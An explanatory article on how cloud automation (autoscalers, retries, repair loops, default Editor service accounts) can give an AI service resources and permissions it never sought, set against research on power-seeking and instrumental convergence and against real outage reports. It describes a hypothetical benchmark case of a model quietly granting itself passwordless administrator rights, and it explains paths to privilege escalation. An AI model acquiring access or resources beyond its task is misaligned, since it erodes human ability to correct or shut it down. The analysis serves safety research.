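# How AI systems can gain resources and permissions through infrastructure automation, without seeking them

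## Power-seeking, permissions and the automation around AI systems

AI systems commonly run on rented computers in data centres (the cloud). Software manages these computers with little human attention. It adds machines when work piles up, restarts programs that crash and gives each new machine an identity with permissions attached. An AI system can therefore gain resources and permissions without doing anything to get them. AI safety researchers have a separate, older concern that an AI with almost any goal might find extra resources and access useful, and so seek them. *Privilege accumulation* is growth over time in the permissions and resources a system can use, beyond what its task needs, whether the system sought them or the automation supplied them.

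Suppose a company uses a language model to read insurance claims. The service runs on Google Kubernetes Engine, a product for running many copies of a program across a group of machines. At midnight a customer uploads several years of old claims. Software that measures the queue starts more copies of the service until the existing machines are full and some copies are waiting for room. The feature described in Google Cloud's *Configure node pool auto-creation* then creates a new group of machines for the waiting copies, within the processor and memory limits the operator has set.

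Each new machine acts under a service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person. According to Google Cloud's *Configure GKE node service accounts*, the machine gets the project's default service account unless the operator names another. The company gave its original machines an account with narrow permissions but never chose one for machines that the automation creates. In many older projects, the default account has a role called Editor. Tenable's security check *Ensure That Instances Are Not Configured To Use the Default Service Account* warns that this role gives read and write access to most Google Cloud services. By morning, the claims service has three times as many machines, and some of its copies run on machines whose account can alter most of what the company keeps in that project. No engineer asked for either change, and the model only read claims overnight.

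This can happen only under several conditions. The project must be old, because Google changed the automatic Editor grant in May 2024 but left existing projects as they were, according to Binadox's *Securing GCP*, a vendor's guide. The operator must have set a wider list of scopes than the one in Google's example command for switching the feature on. Scopes are a second filter, and the example's list confines new machines to logging, monitoring and reading stored files. The copies must also be able to reach the account of the machine they run on, which some configurations prevent. An old project with careless defaults like these is not unusual. The service never needed the access that came with the machines, though it arguably needed the machines themselves, at least until the queue emptied.

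### Why AI safety research watches for acquisition

People can correct a badly behaved AI as long as they can switch it off, retrain it or take away its access, and all of this gets harder as the AI gains resources and permissions. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a benchmark that puts language models in charge of a Linux machine, treats power-seeking as a key driver of "loss of control", when humans can no longer reliably adjust or shut down an AI system. *Power-seeking* here means acquiring resources or access, or avoiding oversight, beyond what the assigned task requires. It doesn't require malice or deceit, since, as Azarm and colleagues point out, an agent can seek power while believing that this serves the goal it was given.

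The argument for expecting power-seeking from a machine without human ambitions goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to take more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help it play chess, as they would help with almost any goal. Nothing in the goal of winning at chess weighs against harming others. In the best-known wording of the general claim, from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely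 to pursue them. This is usually called *instrumental convergence*.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the idea into theorems. Their setting is the Markov decision process, a map of states in which an agent moves around and collects a reward that depends on where it is. They define the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

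POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the best total reward available from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. We can tell that the second position is stronger without knowing which rewards the agent is pursuing.

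The proof that agents tend to choose such positions works by swapping labels. Suppose the room on the right offers every option that the room on the left offers, plus one more. For any assignment of rewards that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states makes right the better choice. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left, which is all that "most reward functions" means in the theorem. Shutdown is often a state the agent cannot leave, so in this sense most reward functions favour staying on, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

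Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. This is the part of their work that bears most directly on machines and accounts. Their proofs cover perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments, and they acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replaces the reward-collecting setup with decision trees. Each branch at a fork offers a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent could bring about through its later choices. The agent maximises expected utility, and its goals are random. Tarsney makes few assumptions about the random process: it favours no outcome in advance, rules out no set of goals, and almost surely gives the agent something to care about. If one branch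 offers every lottery the other does and more, the agent is more likely to take it. If the branch widens the range in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney gives money, energy and computing power as examples of resources that could widen the range in this way, but concedes that treating them as useful for every end takes quite a bit of idealisation.

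Real choices are rarely so simple, since most options make some outcomes possible and others impossible. For such choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two branches. On the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. On the second, it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes prefers the first branch, where it can rule out the bad one and be certain of success, compared with a 5/6 chance on the second. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second branch, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Which branch confers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, which the argument was supposed to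 work without knowing.

So Tarsney's answer to the question in his title is a partial yes. The prediction that AI agents will seek power is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve nearly any goal. It is weaker where many actors compete, because seeking power is then risky and closes off other options. A claims-reading model in a data centre is plainly in the second situation. Tarsney also leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and notes that training could make these systems averse to seeking power.

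Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference that an agent will pursue power because power would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue some power may still not pursue a catastrophic amount. He also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour from what most reward functions favour. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of states in which the agent can only count sheep, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering the network and never leaving. So either the shutdown problem has an easy fix, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a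 more mixed verdict, finding that random desires do bias a rational agent towards certain choices, including those that preserve its desires and those that leave less to chance.

Thorstad's objections are strong against the argument for catastrophe that they target, but much weaker against a modest version of the claim. An agent that plans towards a goal will often have a reason to take extra computing power or access when these are easy to get and nothing else it values weighs against taking them. That is enough to justify monitoring whether AI systems acquire either.

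However, all of these arguments go from an agent's goals to what it acquires, and it is a mistake to use them to infer its goals from what it has acquired. The claims service now has Editor access, and an auditor who saw only its permissions before and after the change could easily conclude that it had sought that access. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent's power depends on the state it is in, however it got there. A system that automation has moved into a stronger position therefore has just as much power as one that worked its way there, even though it did not seek that power.

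### Machines, roles and control loops

A customer rents computing resources from a provider such as Google through a *cloud account*. The machines, stored files and databases that the customer uses belong to the account, and the provider bills it for them. The account usually has *quotas*, which are fixed limits on how much of a resource it may use. Most of the machines are virtual, meaning that each is a share of a larger physical computer. An AI service runs as several identical copies of a program spread over these machines, so that the service keeps running if one fails and operators can add copies as demand rises.

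The model itself is a large file of numbers that the copies load. Accounts and permissions belong to the program around the model or to the machine it runs on, and the model can use them only as far as that program turns its output into actions. If the claims service only returns a summary of each claim, the model can do nothing with the service's new Editor access, but it may be able to do a great deal if the service is an *agent*, a model together with a program that carries out the commands the model chooses.

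Control loops do most of the routine management. A *control loop* is software that repeatedly compares a measured state with a target and acts to close the gap. The *Controllers* page for Kubernetes, the open-source system that underlies Google's product, uses a thermostat as an example. The setting is the desired state, the room's temperature is the current state, and the thermostat switches equipment on or off to bring the temperature to the setting. If an operator declares that ten copies of a program should run, one loop might count eight and request two more. Another finds machines for them, and if there is no room, a third can rent a new machine. An *autoscaler* is a control loop that adds or removes machines or program copies as load changes. In the claims case, one autoscaler's output, a set of waiting copies, became another's input.

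Kubernetes is designed around many simple control loops rather than one large one, so that the failure of a single loop does limited damage. Each loop reports the state it has produced, and others may act on the report, much as a separate controller might turn on a frost heater in a very cold room. But no loop is designed to check their combined effect. On the night of the claims, every step was correct by its own target, but none of the targets specified how much access a claims reader should have.

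Permissions work through roles and credentials. A *role* is a named set of permissions that a person, program or agent can act under. A *credential* proves an identity to the provider, and can be a password, a key or a short-lived token. When a program tries to delete a stored file, it sends a credential with the request. The provider identifies the credential's account, looks up that account's roles and checks whether any of them includes permission to delete the file. It doesn't check whether the program's task called for the deletion.

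For that reason, security engineers rely on *least privilege*, the principle that each program or person holds only the permissions its task needs. Google Cloud specifies a minimum role for the machines in a cluster, which covers system tasks like logging and monitoring. The new machines' excess permissions were roughly those that Editor grants beyond this minimum role.

Resources are how much a system can use, and permissions are what it may do. Machines cost money and show up on a bill, and an operator can cap their number. One of Google Cloud's sample configurations limits the whole cluster to ten processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory and four graphics chips, though operators who use only the newer setting for individual workloads needn't set any limit. A permission costs nothing to hold, and no comparable number caps the total. A single permission, such as the right to grant roles to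 others, can matter more than a thousand machines. Permission to create machines can also lead to more machines, and new machines can bring new permissions, as in the claims case, where they came with a new account.

### Three kinds of escalation

*Environment-driven escalation* is a gain in access or resources that the surrounding automation produces and that would occur whatever the agent's goals. In the claims service, for example, a model with entirely different goals would gain the same machines and the same Editor account if it had the same workload.

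*Agent-driven escalation* is a gain that results from actions the agent chose. Azarm and colleagues illustrate what their benchmark looks for with a task in which a model must create a user called "auditor" who can only read the system's logs. The model creates the user and, unprompted, also edits the file that controls administrator rights so that it can act as administrator without a password. This example is hypothetical, not a result from their tests. A gain can be agent-driven without being power-seeking, for instance when an agent requests a permission that its task requires.

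In *joint escalation*, a gain in resources or permissions requires both the agent's actions and the surrounding automation. For example, a coding agent might find its tests slow and launch two hundred of them at once. An autoscaler then detects the waiting tests and rents thirty machines. The existing machines would have been enough if the agent had run the tests one at a time, and the tests would have queued if the cluster had been a fixed size. The agent may never have represented the machines, in its plan or anywhere else.

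The end state can look identical in all three cases, so telling them apart takes tests that vary the agent and the automation separately. Two larger questions remain. The first is how much automation can acquire for an AI system that does nothing to cause this, within the limits set by quotas, budgets and permission checks. The second concerns the threat model, which is the written account of how a system could cause harm that its operators use to choose defences. Should it record a gain that nobody sought as a fault in the infrastructure, or as part of what the AI could do if its goals turned out to be bad?

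## How retries and autoscalers increase computing use

An autoscaler adds capacity when measured load rises, whatever the load consists of. In the claims example, the load was real work from a customer who had uploaded several years of files. But programs in a data centre also retry failed requests, and during an overload these retries can outnumber the original requests. An autoscaler that counts retries as load will add machines even when users have sent no additional work.

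### How retries multiply load

Requests from one program to another often fail for temporary reasons, such as a dropped connection, and succeed on a second attempt. Most cloud platforms therefore retry by default, according to *RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025). A retry policy sets how many more attempts a program makes and how long it waits between them.

Suppose each attempt fails with probability p and the policy allows r retries. The program always makes the first attempt. It makes the second only if the first fails, which has probability p, and the third only if the first two both fail, which has probability p². On average, the number of attempts per request is

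1 + p + p² + … + p^r

Retries add the most load when a service is already failing. With up to four retries per request, a 1% failure rate increases load by about 1%, while a 90% failure rate increases it to about 4.1 times its original size.

This treats p as fixed. If the attempts fail because the service is overloaded, each retry makes the overload worse, and p rises. Tavori and colleagues work out where it settles. Let λ be the number of new requests per second, μ the number the service can handle, and k the number of attempts each request gets, counting the first. A request fails for good only if all k attempts fail, which has probability p^k. In a steady overload, that share must equal the share of demand that exceeds capacity, 1 − μ/λ. So

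p = (1 − μ/λ)^(1/k)

Suppose the claims service can read 100 claims a second, 120 arrive, and each gets up to five attempts. Then p, the chance that an attempt fails, is about 0.70, each claim generates 2.77 attempts on average, and the service receives 332 requests a second. Demand exceeds capacity by only 20%, but retries raise the load to more than three times capacity. The service still completes 100 claims a second, and one claim in six still fails, as it would without retries. The model is an approximation that assumes a long, steady overload in which every attempt is equally likely to fail, but it closely matched the simulated queues that Tavori and colleagues compared it with.

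When several layers of a system each retry failed calls, the number of attempts multiplies. Suppose a customer's upload program calls a web gateway, which calls the claims service, which calls a document service, which calls a database. Each of the four callers makes up to three attempts. If the database is down, the document service tries it three times and reports a failure. The claims service then calls the document service again, which sets off three more attempts, and so on up the chain. One upload can cause up to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 database calls, if every attempt fails and every caller waits for the layers below it to give up. No single retry policy looks excessive, and a different team may have written each one.

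The usual precaution is *exponential backoff*, in which a program doubles its wait after each failure. Engineers often add *jitter*, a random variation in the wait, so that thousands of programs don't retry at the same moment. Both work well against short faults. When Tavori and colleagues simulated a sustained overload, programs using either technique kept sending large numbers of retries, and requests took much longer to finish.

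### What an autoscaler does with the extra load

The Kubernetes autoscaler for program copies uses a simple rule:

new copies = current copies × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

Suppose the claims service has ten copies, each able to read ten claims a second, and the operator has set a target of eight claims a second per copy to leave some slack. The autoscaler measures incoming requests per copy. If 120 claims arrive each second and there are no retries, the measured load is 12 requests a second per copy, and the rule gives 10 × 12 ÷ 8 = 15 copies, which is the right number for the demand.

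With up to five attempts per claim, the same 120 claims produce 332 requests a second, or 33.2 per copy. The rule now gives 10 × 33.2 ÷ 8 = 41.5, which rounds up to 42 copies. The operator pays for 27 more copies than the claims would need without retries. This is a simple case of environment-driven escalation, since standard networking code produces the retries, a formula sets the number of copies, and neither depends on what the model is trying to do.

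The excess is temporary, because 42 copies can handle 420 requests a second, so claims succeed at the first attempt and the retries stop. Measured load falls to about 2.9 requests a second per copy, and the same rule now gives 15 copies. The surplus remains until the autoscaler removes the extra copies, and how soon it does so depends on its settings. Kubernetes waits five minutes by default, and it requires the operator to set a maximum number of copies in advance. An autoscaler that tracks processor use would probably overshoot less in a single step, because each copy's processor use has an upper limit, but it could take several such steps while the overload continued.

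### Measuring the cost of a retry storm

Tavori and colleagues tested the effect on two products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Lambda runs a short program for each request and bills for the program's running time. DynamoDB is a database, and in the mode they used, the customer pays for a certain capacity, which an autoscaler adjusts. Each incoming request started one Lambda run, which tried to write one record to the database. Lambda scales almost instantly, but DynamoDB has to measure traffic before adjusting its capacity, so it falls behind when traffic suddenly increases.

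Five minutes into the test, the researchers raised the request rate by 200%. Lambda kept up, but the DynamoDB database took almost 20 minutes and several rounds of scaling to stabilise. In the meantime it rejected writes, and the Lambda runs waited and retried under AWS's default settings. At the worst point, the average run took 2,000% longer than usual, and Lambda costs rose by up to 2,000%. The database settled at a capacity of 448 requests a second, about 17% more than the 383 the traffic needed. DynamoDB reduces capacity only after use has been low for more than 15 consecutive minutes, so the higher charges could last for hours or even days.

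The researchers then repeated the test with retries switched off. The long delays disappeared, and the database did not overshoot. Since the application, the rise in traffic and the scaling setup were the same in both runs, the retries explain the difference.

Most of the increase in the Lambda bill paid for time that programs spent waiting for a database, and an AI system can't do anything with a waiting program. The spare database capacity was smaller, but the application could use it until the autoscaler removed it.

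A second test used Bookinfo, a demonstration website with four services, running on Kubernetes. Istio, a traffic manager, handled requests between the services and allowed up to five attempts per request. All four services used the default Kubernetes autoscaler, but the researchers made one, Reviews, slower to scale. When traffic surged, the service that calls Reviews grew quickly and kept retrying its failed requests. Reviews eventually grew to about three times the size it reached when the researchers repeated the test with retries disabled. Without retries, it also finished growing five minutes earlier, and the share of rejected requests was slightly lower, at 4% instead of 5%.

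Tavori and colleagues propose the RetryGuard system as a remedy. It monitors the rate of failed requests, switches retries off when that rate stays above a threshold for some time, and switches them on again when it drops. They compared it with three retry policies from AWS's software development kit for Python, running the same Lambda and DynamoDB application three times under each policy. "Legacy" is the kit's default, "Standard" uses exponential backoff with jitter, and "Adaptive" also limits the rate of retries according to how many requests are getting through.

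| Retry policy | Retries per request | Requests rejected | Bill relative to RetryGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.29 |
| Standard | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.29 |
| Adaptive | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.67 |
| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1.00 |

The application and traffic were the same throughout, and the share of requests that failed was nearly the same. A customer on the default policy would have paid ten times as much for the same number of successful writes. The measurements run from the rise in traffic until the system is stable again, so a policy that delays recovery also increases the measured cost.

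In the Bookinfo version of this comparison, the whole system peaked at 616 copies with Istio's default retries and 209 with RetryGuard, under the same load and with the same autoscalers, including the slow one on Reviews. RetryGuard also cut total memory use by 55% and average response time from 5.17 seconds to 4.02. Istio's default produced only 0.31 retries per request on average. That was enough to triple the number of copies presumably because the retries were concentrated in the minutes when Reviews was short of capacity and its autoscaler was calculating how much to add.

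These experiments are good for showing cause and effect but much less useful for estimating how often the problem occurs. The researchers chose a sudden surge and a pair of services that scale at different speeds, the conditions in which retries do the most harm. They also have a remedy to promote, and it has drawbacks. One faster-reacting setting cut unnecessary retries by over 90% in a light overload but raised rejections under normal load from 1.0% to 5.3%. The runs with retries switched off don't depend on the remedy, and they are the best evidence here that automation can acquire capacity nobody needs. Tavori and colleagues add that cloud providers may have little incentive to fix the problem, because the wasted computing adds to their revenue.

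### Overloads that outlast their cause

In the worked example, adding copies ended the retries, but without enough extra capacity, a retry storm can continue long after the surge that started it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for a failure that a feedback loop sustains after its trigger has gone.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients give up on a request after nine seconds and retry up to three times. The load jumps to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5. The queue is still full 600 seconds later, even though the server again has more capacity than demand. Once about a hundred requests are waiting, a new one has to wait ten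 seconds. By then the client has given up and sent another copy, so the server spends its time on requests that clients have already abandoned.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) is the main evidence that this happens in practice. It covers 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, 21 of them found in hundreds of public incident reports and one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures, and one failure at IBM lasted more than three days. About 45% of the triggers were unnoticed bugs or engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, and around 35% of the incidents involved a load spike.

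The Twitter case involved no retries. Engineers were running a load test on a busy day when a queue of jobs began to build up. The longer queue used more memory, so the program spent more time clearing memory, which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue further. The success rate stopped falling only after the engineers cut the load several times.

Huang and colleagues also offer a rule for when a system is safe, meaning that it will recover from any temporary trigger on its own. A system is safe if its normal load is below capacity ÷ w, where w is the largest factor by which feedback can worsen the ratio of load to capacity. If retries are the only feedback and each request is retried at most twice, load can at most triple, so a service is safe while it runs below a third of its capacity. If the number of retries is unlimited, no level of load is safe. One database cluster in the study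 ran at 10% to 30% of capacity and recovered by itself after a large spike.

Few operators want to pay for three times the machines they normally need, so they knowingly run their systems above the safe level. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

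Companies publish reports on their worst outages, so the study's 22 cases are weak evidence of how common smaller outages are. Huang and colleagues also mark some cases as only plausible, because the reports were too vague to confirm a feedback loop. A metastable failure is not in itself a gain in resources. The affected systems did less useful work, engineers recovered by reducing load in more than half of the cases, and the listed remedies include more capacity in only five of the 21 public cases. But a metastable failure can keep measured load high for hours after a brief surge, and an autoscaler that responds to that measurement will keep adding copies until it reaches a limit or the failure ends. Some of that capacity is useful, since adding enough of it is a recognised way to end the failure.

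### Is overload the cause or a symptom?

Huang and colleagues describe a metastable failure as an overload from which a system cannot recover without help. In later work, Alvaro and colleagues also describe an overload, but one that can eventually end without help. They model a service as a continuous-time Markov chain, a system that jumps between states at random moments. Each state records how many requests are in the system and how many have failed and are waiting to be retried. A metastable region is a set of states that the system is very unlikely to leave in the short run, though it eventually will. This lets engineers calculate the expected recovery time. In the paper's example, that time rises sharply once the queue can grow beyond about 75 requests, and limiting the load to 8 requests a second brings a quick recovery. The method gives accurate numbers only after the researchers adjust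 the model to match simulations. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a companion paper by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, also ties the phenomenon to overload, defining it as a "self-sustaining congestive collapse".

Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, consider this too narrow. Their definition compares two identical systems, one fresh and one that has just been through a shock. The shocked system is in a metastable state if some input, given to both, would produce outputs that keep differing forever. The definition does not require overload. They prove that a feedback cycle is necessary for metastability but not sufficient, since an ordinary queue has such a cycle, in that its length depends on its earlier length, and always recovers. One of their model systems responds to a spike by repeating it every second round forever. They also report seeing oscillations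 in their own data centres.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that Huang and colleagues describe the symptoms of metastable failures but miss the cause, a cycle of components in which each destabilises the next by trying to stabilise itself. Whether the cycle produces a failure depends on the order in which the system does things. In the paper's model of a retry storm, the server can handle 35 requests per step and normal demand is 30. After a long enough surge, retries fill the queue, and the server wastes its capacity on requests it has already answered. The failure never occurs if the server keeps retries in a separate queue and handles new requests first, even with no added capacity and no customers turned away.

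A real example comes from an online gaming platform, where a cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server stopped sending its regular status messages, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After some servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and failed to send their status messages, so the manager put them to sleep too. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so too few servers were running when the new ones started. The new servers then became overloaded and also failed to send their messages. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

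This case is a weaker counterexample than Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest. Overloaded servers are part of the cycle and stay overloaded after the trigger has gone, so Huang and colleagues could reasonably count the case as one of theirs. The repeating spike in the 2025 model is a clearer counterexample, though it comes from a toy system. The criticism of remedies is more persuasive, because if changing the order of work can end a retry storm, the extra capacity that an autoscaler rents is often avoidable. In the gaming case, control loops acting on each other left the platform short of servers, which shows that such interactions don't always produce growth.

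Exponential backoff prevents the failure in the 2026 model but did little in the overload that Tavori and colleagues simulated. They studied periods when new requests alone exceeded capacity, so the server could not have handled them all however retries were timed. In the 2026 model, demand has already fallen below capacity, so clients only need to delay retries long enough for the server to clear its queue.

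### Two outages at cloud providers

Cloud providers' incident reports describe the same mechanisms at a much larger scale. At 7:30 a.m. on 7 December 2021, an automated process at AWS began adding capacity to one of the company's services in Northern Virginia. According to AWS (2021), this caused many programs on a separate internal network to behave unexpectedly and open a surge of connections, which overwhelmed the devices linking the two networks. Requests slowed down or failed, and the programs responded by sending more, which prolonged the congestion. The programs were designed to send requests less often during congestion, but an undetected fault in code that had been in use for years kept them from doing so adequately. The devices took almost seven hours to recover fully.

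In this outage a scaling action caused the retries, the reverse of the order in the RetryGuard tests. The storm didn't affect running machines, but it made it hard for customers to start new ones until the afternoon and prevented AWS's container services from restarting any container (a packaged copy of a program) that failed. The engineers worked slowly, partly because the congestion had cut off their monitoring data. Afterwards, AWS disabled the scaling activity that had set off the outage and said it had enough capacity to do without it in the near term.

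Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began with a bug in Service Control, the program that checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy change with blank fields spread around the world within seconds and made the program crash repeatedly. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had bypassed the faulty code within 40. But in the largest regions, copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded a database table by all sending requests to it at once. They lacked randomised exponential backoff, which would have spread the requests out. Google had to limit how fast new copies could start, and the region in Iowa took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

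As far as the two reports show, neither outage left anyone's system with more machines than it needed. The outages are evidence that retries and automatic scaling can reinforce each other in ways that experienced engineers fail to foresee, but the evidence for surplus capacity still comes mainly from the experiments. As one of its repairs, Google said it would redesign Service Control to "fail open", so that requests still go through when one of its checks breaks. This would help keep services running, but if the change covers quota checks, a similar crash could let an autoscaler exceed a limit that would normally stop it.

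Physical capacity is harder to get around. In October 2026, a power failure shut down one zone in Google's London region. Google Cloud (2026) reported that Kubernetes clusters that had lost machines there added others in the two neighbouring zones. The load was real this time, and many customers' systems needed to move at once. The clusters could add machines only while the neighbouring zones had spare capacity, and the autoscalers slowed down because the service they use to rent machines was overloaded.

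## How self-healing systems claim resources and restore settings

Autoscalers change the number of machines to suit the load. Other control loops keep a system the way its operators described it, whatever the load. Engineers call this automatic repair *self-healing*. It includes restarting programs, replacing machines and restoring a declared configuration. Although self-healing is meant only to return a system to an earlier condition, it has used up a storage cluster's free space and, in one case, restarted a program that engineers had stopped on purpose.

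### The repair loop

A repair loop is a control loop whose target is a *declared state*, which operators write in advance, such as "ten copies of the claims reader". It checks the *observed state*, usually through status messages from the copies or their responses to test requests. If the two states differ, the loop takes a *corrective action*, such as starting a missing copy. It needs no information about the cause, so it responds the same way whether a crash, a failed machine or an engineer's typing error left only nine copies running.

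This makes repair loops simple and fast, but also prone to mistakes. A copy that is busy or cut off from the network looks just like a dead one. The declared state records what operators wanted when they last edited it, so if an engineer stops a copy by hand, the loop will undo the change. Repairs also use resources, so a loop that easily repairs one failure may run out when a thousand occur at once.

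Repair can therefore have three unintended effects. It can claim new resources by building replacements for things it counts as lost, restore something that people removed, or block recovery by keeping healthy machines out of use. The first two can leave a system with more than its operators intended, while the third usually leaves it with less. None of the programs in the incidents below was an AI agent, so the incidents show what the surrounding automation can do by itself.

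### The AWS storage failure of April 2011

AWS customers store data on *volumes*, virtual disks that they attach to rented machines. AWS keeps copies of each volume on several storage servers (nodes). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), a node that loses contact with the node holding its copy treats that node as failed. It then searches the cluster for another node with enough free space, normally finding one within milliseconds, and sends the data there. The nodes keep all existing copies until the new one is safe, so each repair temporarily needs extra space. The customer's machine can't use the volume until the system has chosen which copy will accept changes.

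The design works well when few nodes fail at a time. Suppose a cluster is using 800 of its 1,000 terabytes. If a node holding 10 terabytes fails, the replacement copies need 10 of the 200 free terabytes. If a network fault cuts off nodes holding 300 terabytes, the replacements need 300, so some of the searches for free space must fail, even though every original copy still exists.

On 21 April 2011, engineers began upgrading the capacity of a storage cluster's main network in one zone of Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region. They needed to move traffic off one router and mistakenly sent it to a backup network too small to carry it. Many storage nodes lost both networks at once. When the engineers reversed the change, the nodes reconnected and immediately began searching for space to make new copies of their data. They soon used up the cluster's free space. Nodes that had found none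 kept searching, and about 13% of the zone's volumes were stuck, unable to read or write.

This got worse because the nodes didn't wait long enough between searches, and because a rare bug crashed nodes that were closing many connection requests at once. Each crash left more volumes missing a copy, which led to more searches and more crashes. The crashes left another 5% of the zone's volumes stuck, though others became unstuck as small amounts of space appeared.

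The trouble also spread to zones whose storage was working, because one control service handled requests for new volumes across the whole region. The full cluster couldn't fulfil the requests it received, so they waited through a long time-out and used up the service's capacity to handle others. Engineers switched off volume creation in the affected zone at 2:40 a.m., and at 8:20 they began disconnecting the cluster from the control service. The cluster stopped getting worse after 11:30, when they found a way to block the nodes' useless searches without blocking their other traffic.

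The stuck volumes still needed space, but the cluster would not reuse a crashed node until it had safely replaced all the copies on it, so staff had to move physical servers from elsewhere in the region. They began adding large amounts of capacity at about 2 a.m. on 22 April, and by 12:30 that afternoon they had restored all but 2.2% of the zone's volumes. AWS never recovered a consistent copy of 0.07% of the zone's volumes.

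The repair loops had taken all the free space in the cluster, and then the servers that staff added. Much of that space was presumably unnecessary, since a network fault had made the original copies unreachable without destroying them. One of AWS's remedies fits this reading. After a large interruption, nodes would concentrate on reconnecting to their previous copies and search less often for new space. The company also increased its spare storage. The size of the cluster first limited the loops, but they kept searching until engineers intervened almost 11 hours after the fault.

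A smaller case at Reddit, the discussion site, involved a queue instead of disks. Williams, who led the site's infrastructure team, describes it in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*. Reddit stores the structure of each discussion so that replies appear under the comments they answer. If a reply arrives before its parent comment, the software orders a rebuild of the structure. In early 2016, a busy thread about a major news event slowed comments across the site, so engineers gave the thread its own queue. New replies were then processed before older comments still waiting in the main queue, so replies arrived before their parent comments.

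From then on, every view of the page added another rebuild request. The requests filled the memory of the program that held Reddit's queues, and people could no longer vote, comment or post links anywhere on the site. Restarting that program stopped the buildup of requests but lost the waiting messages. Reddit now limits the length of each queue. According to Williams, if those limits had been in place at the time, comments might have been missing from that one thread for a while, but the rest of the site would have kept working.

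The storage nodes and the rebuild requests both took resources but produced little of use. The same happened in AWS's Lambda service in June 2023, because of scaling rather than repair. As traffic rose, the part of Lambda that receives requests grew larger than it ever had in a single section of the service. AWS found that this exposed a bug that made Lambda set aside computing environments for incoming requests without fully using them. Customers' requests failed while Lambda held capacity meant for them. Engineers ended the problem by shrinking the part that had grown, and they disabled its scaling until they had fixed the bug. A system can therefore have far more resources allocated to it than it is able to use.

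### Reddit's restarted autoscaler

Automated repair can also undo a deliberate human decision, as it did at Reddit later in 2016. Each of the site's servers ran a small program that listed it in a shared registry built with ZooKeeper software. Reddit's autoscaler treated any server missing from the registry as unhealthy, terminated it and had AWS supply another. The autoscaler also replaced failed cache servers, but it did not change how many there were.

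Reddit was moving its systems to a newer type of AWS network, and the registry was the last part to move. *Reddit’s Architecture* (Williams, 2017), the slides for the same talk, describes a plan in which engineers would start a new registry, stop the autoscaler, point the program on each server and then the autoscaler to the new registry, and restart the autoscaler. They stopped the autoscaler because, halfway through the move, it would have looked for servers in the wrong place.

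Reddit's engineers had moved about a third of the servers to a new registry when Puppet made its half-hourly run. Puppet is a configuration management program that keeps a machine running the programs its operators have declared. The declaration still listed the autoscaler as running, so Puppet restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old registry, which no longer listed the moved servers, so it terminated them. Reddit lost hundreds of servers, about a third of its total.

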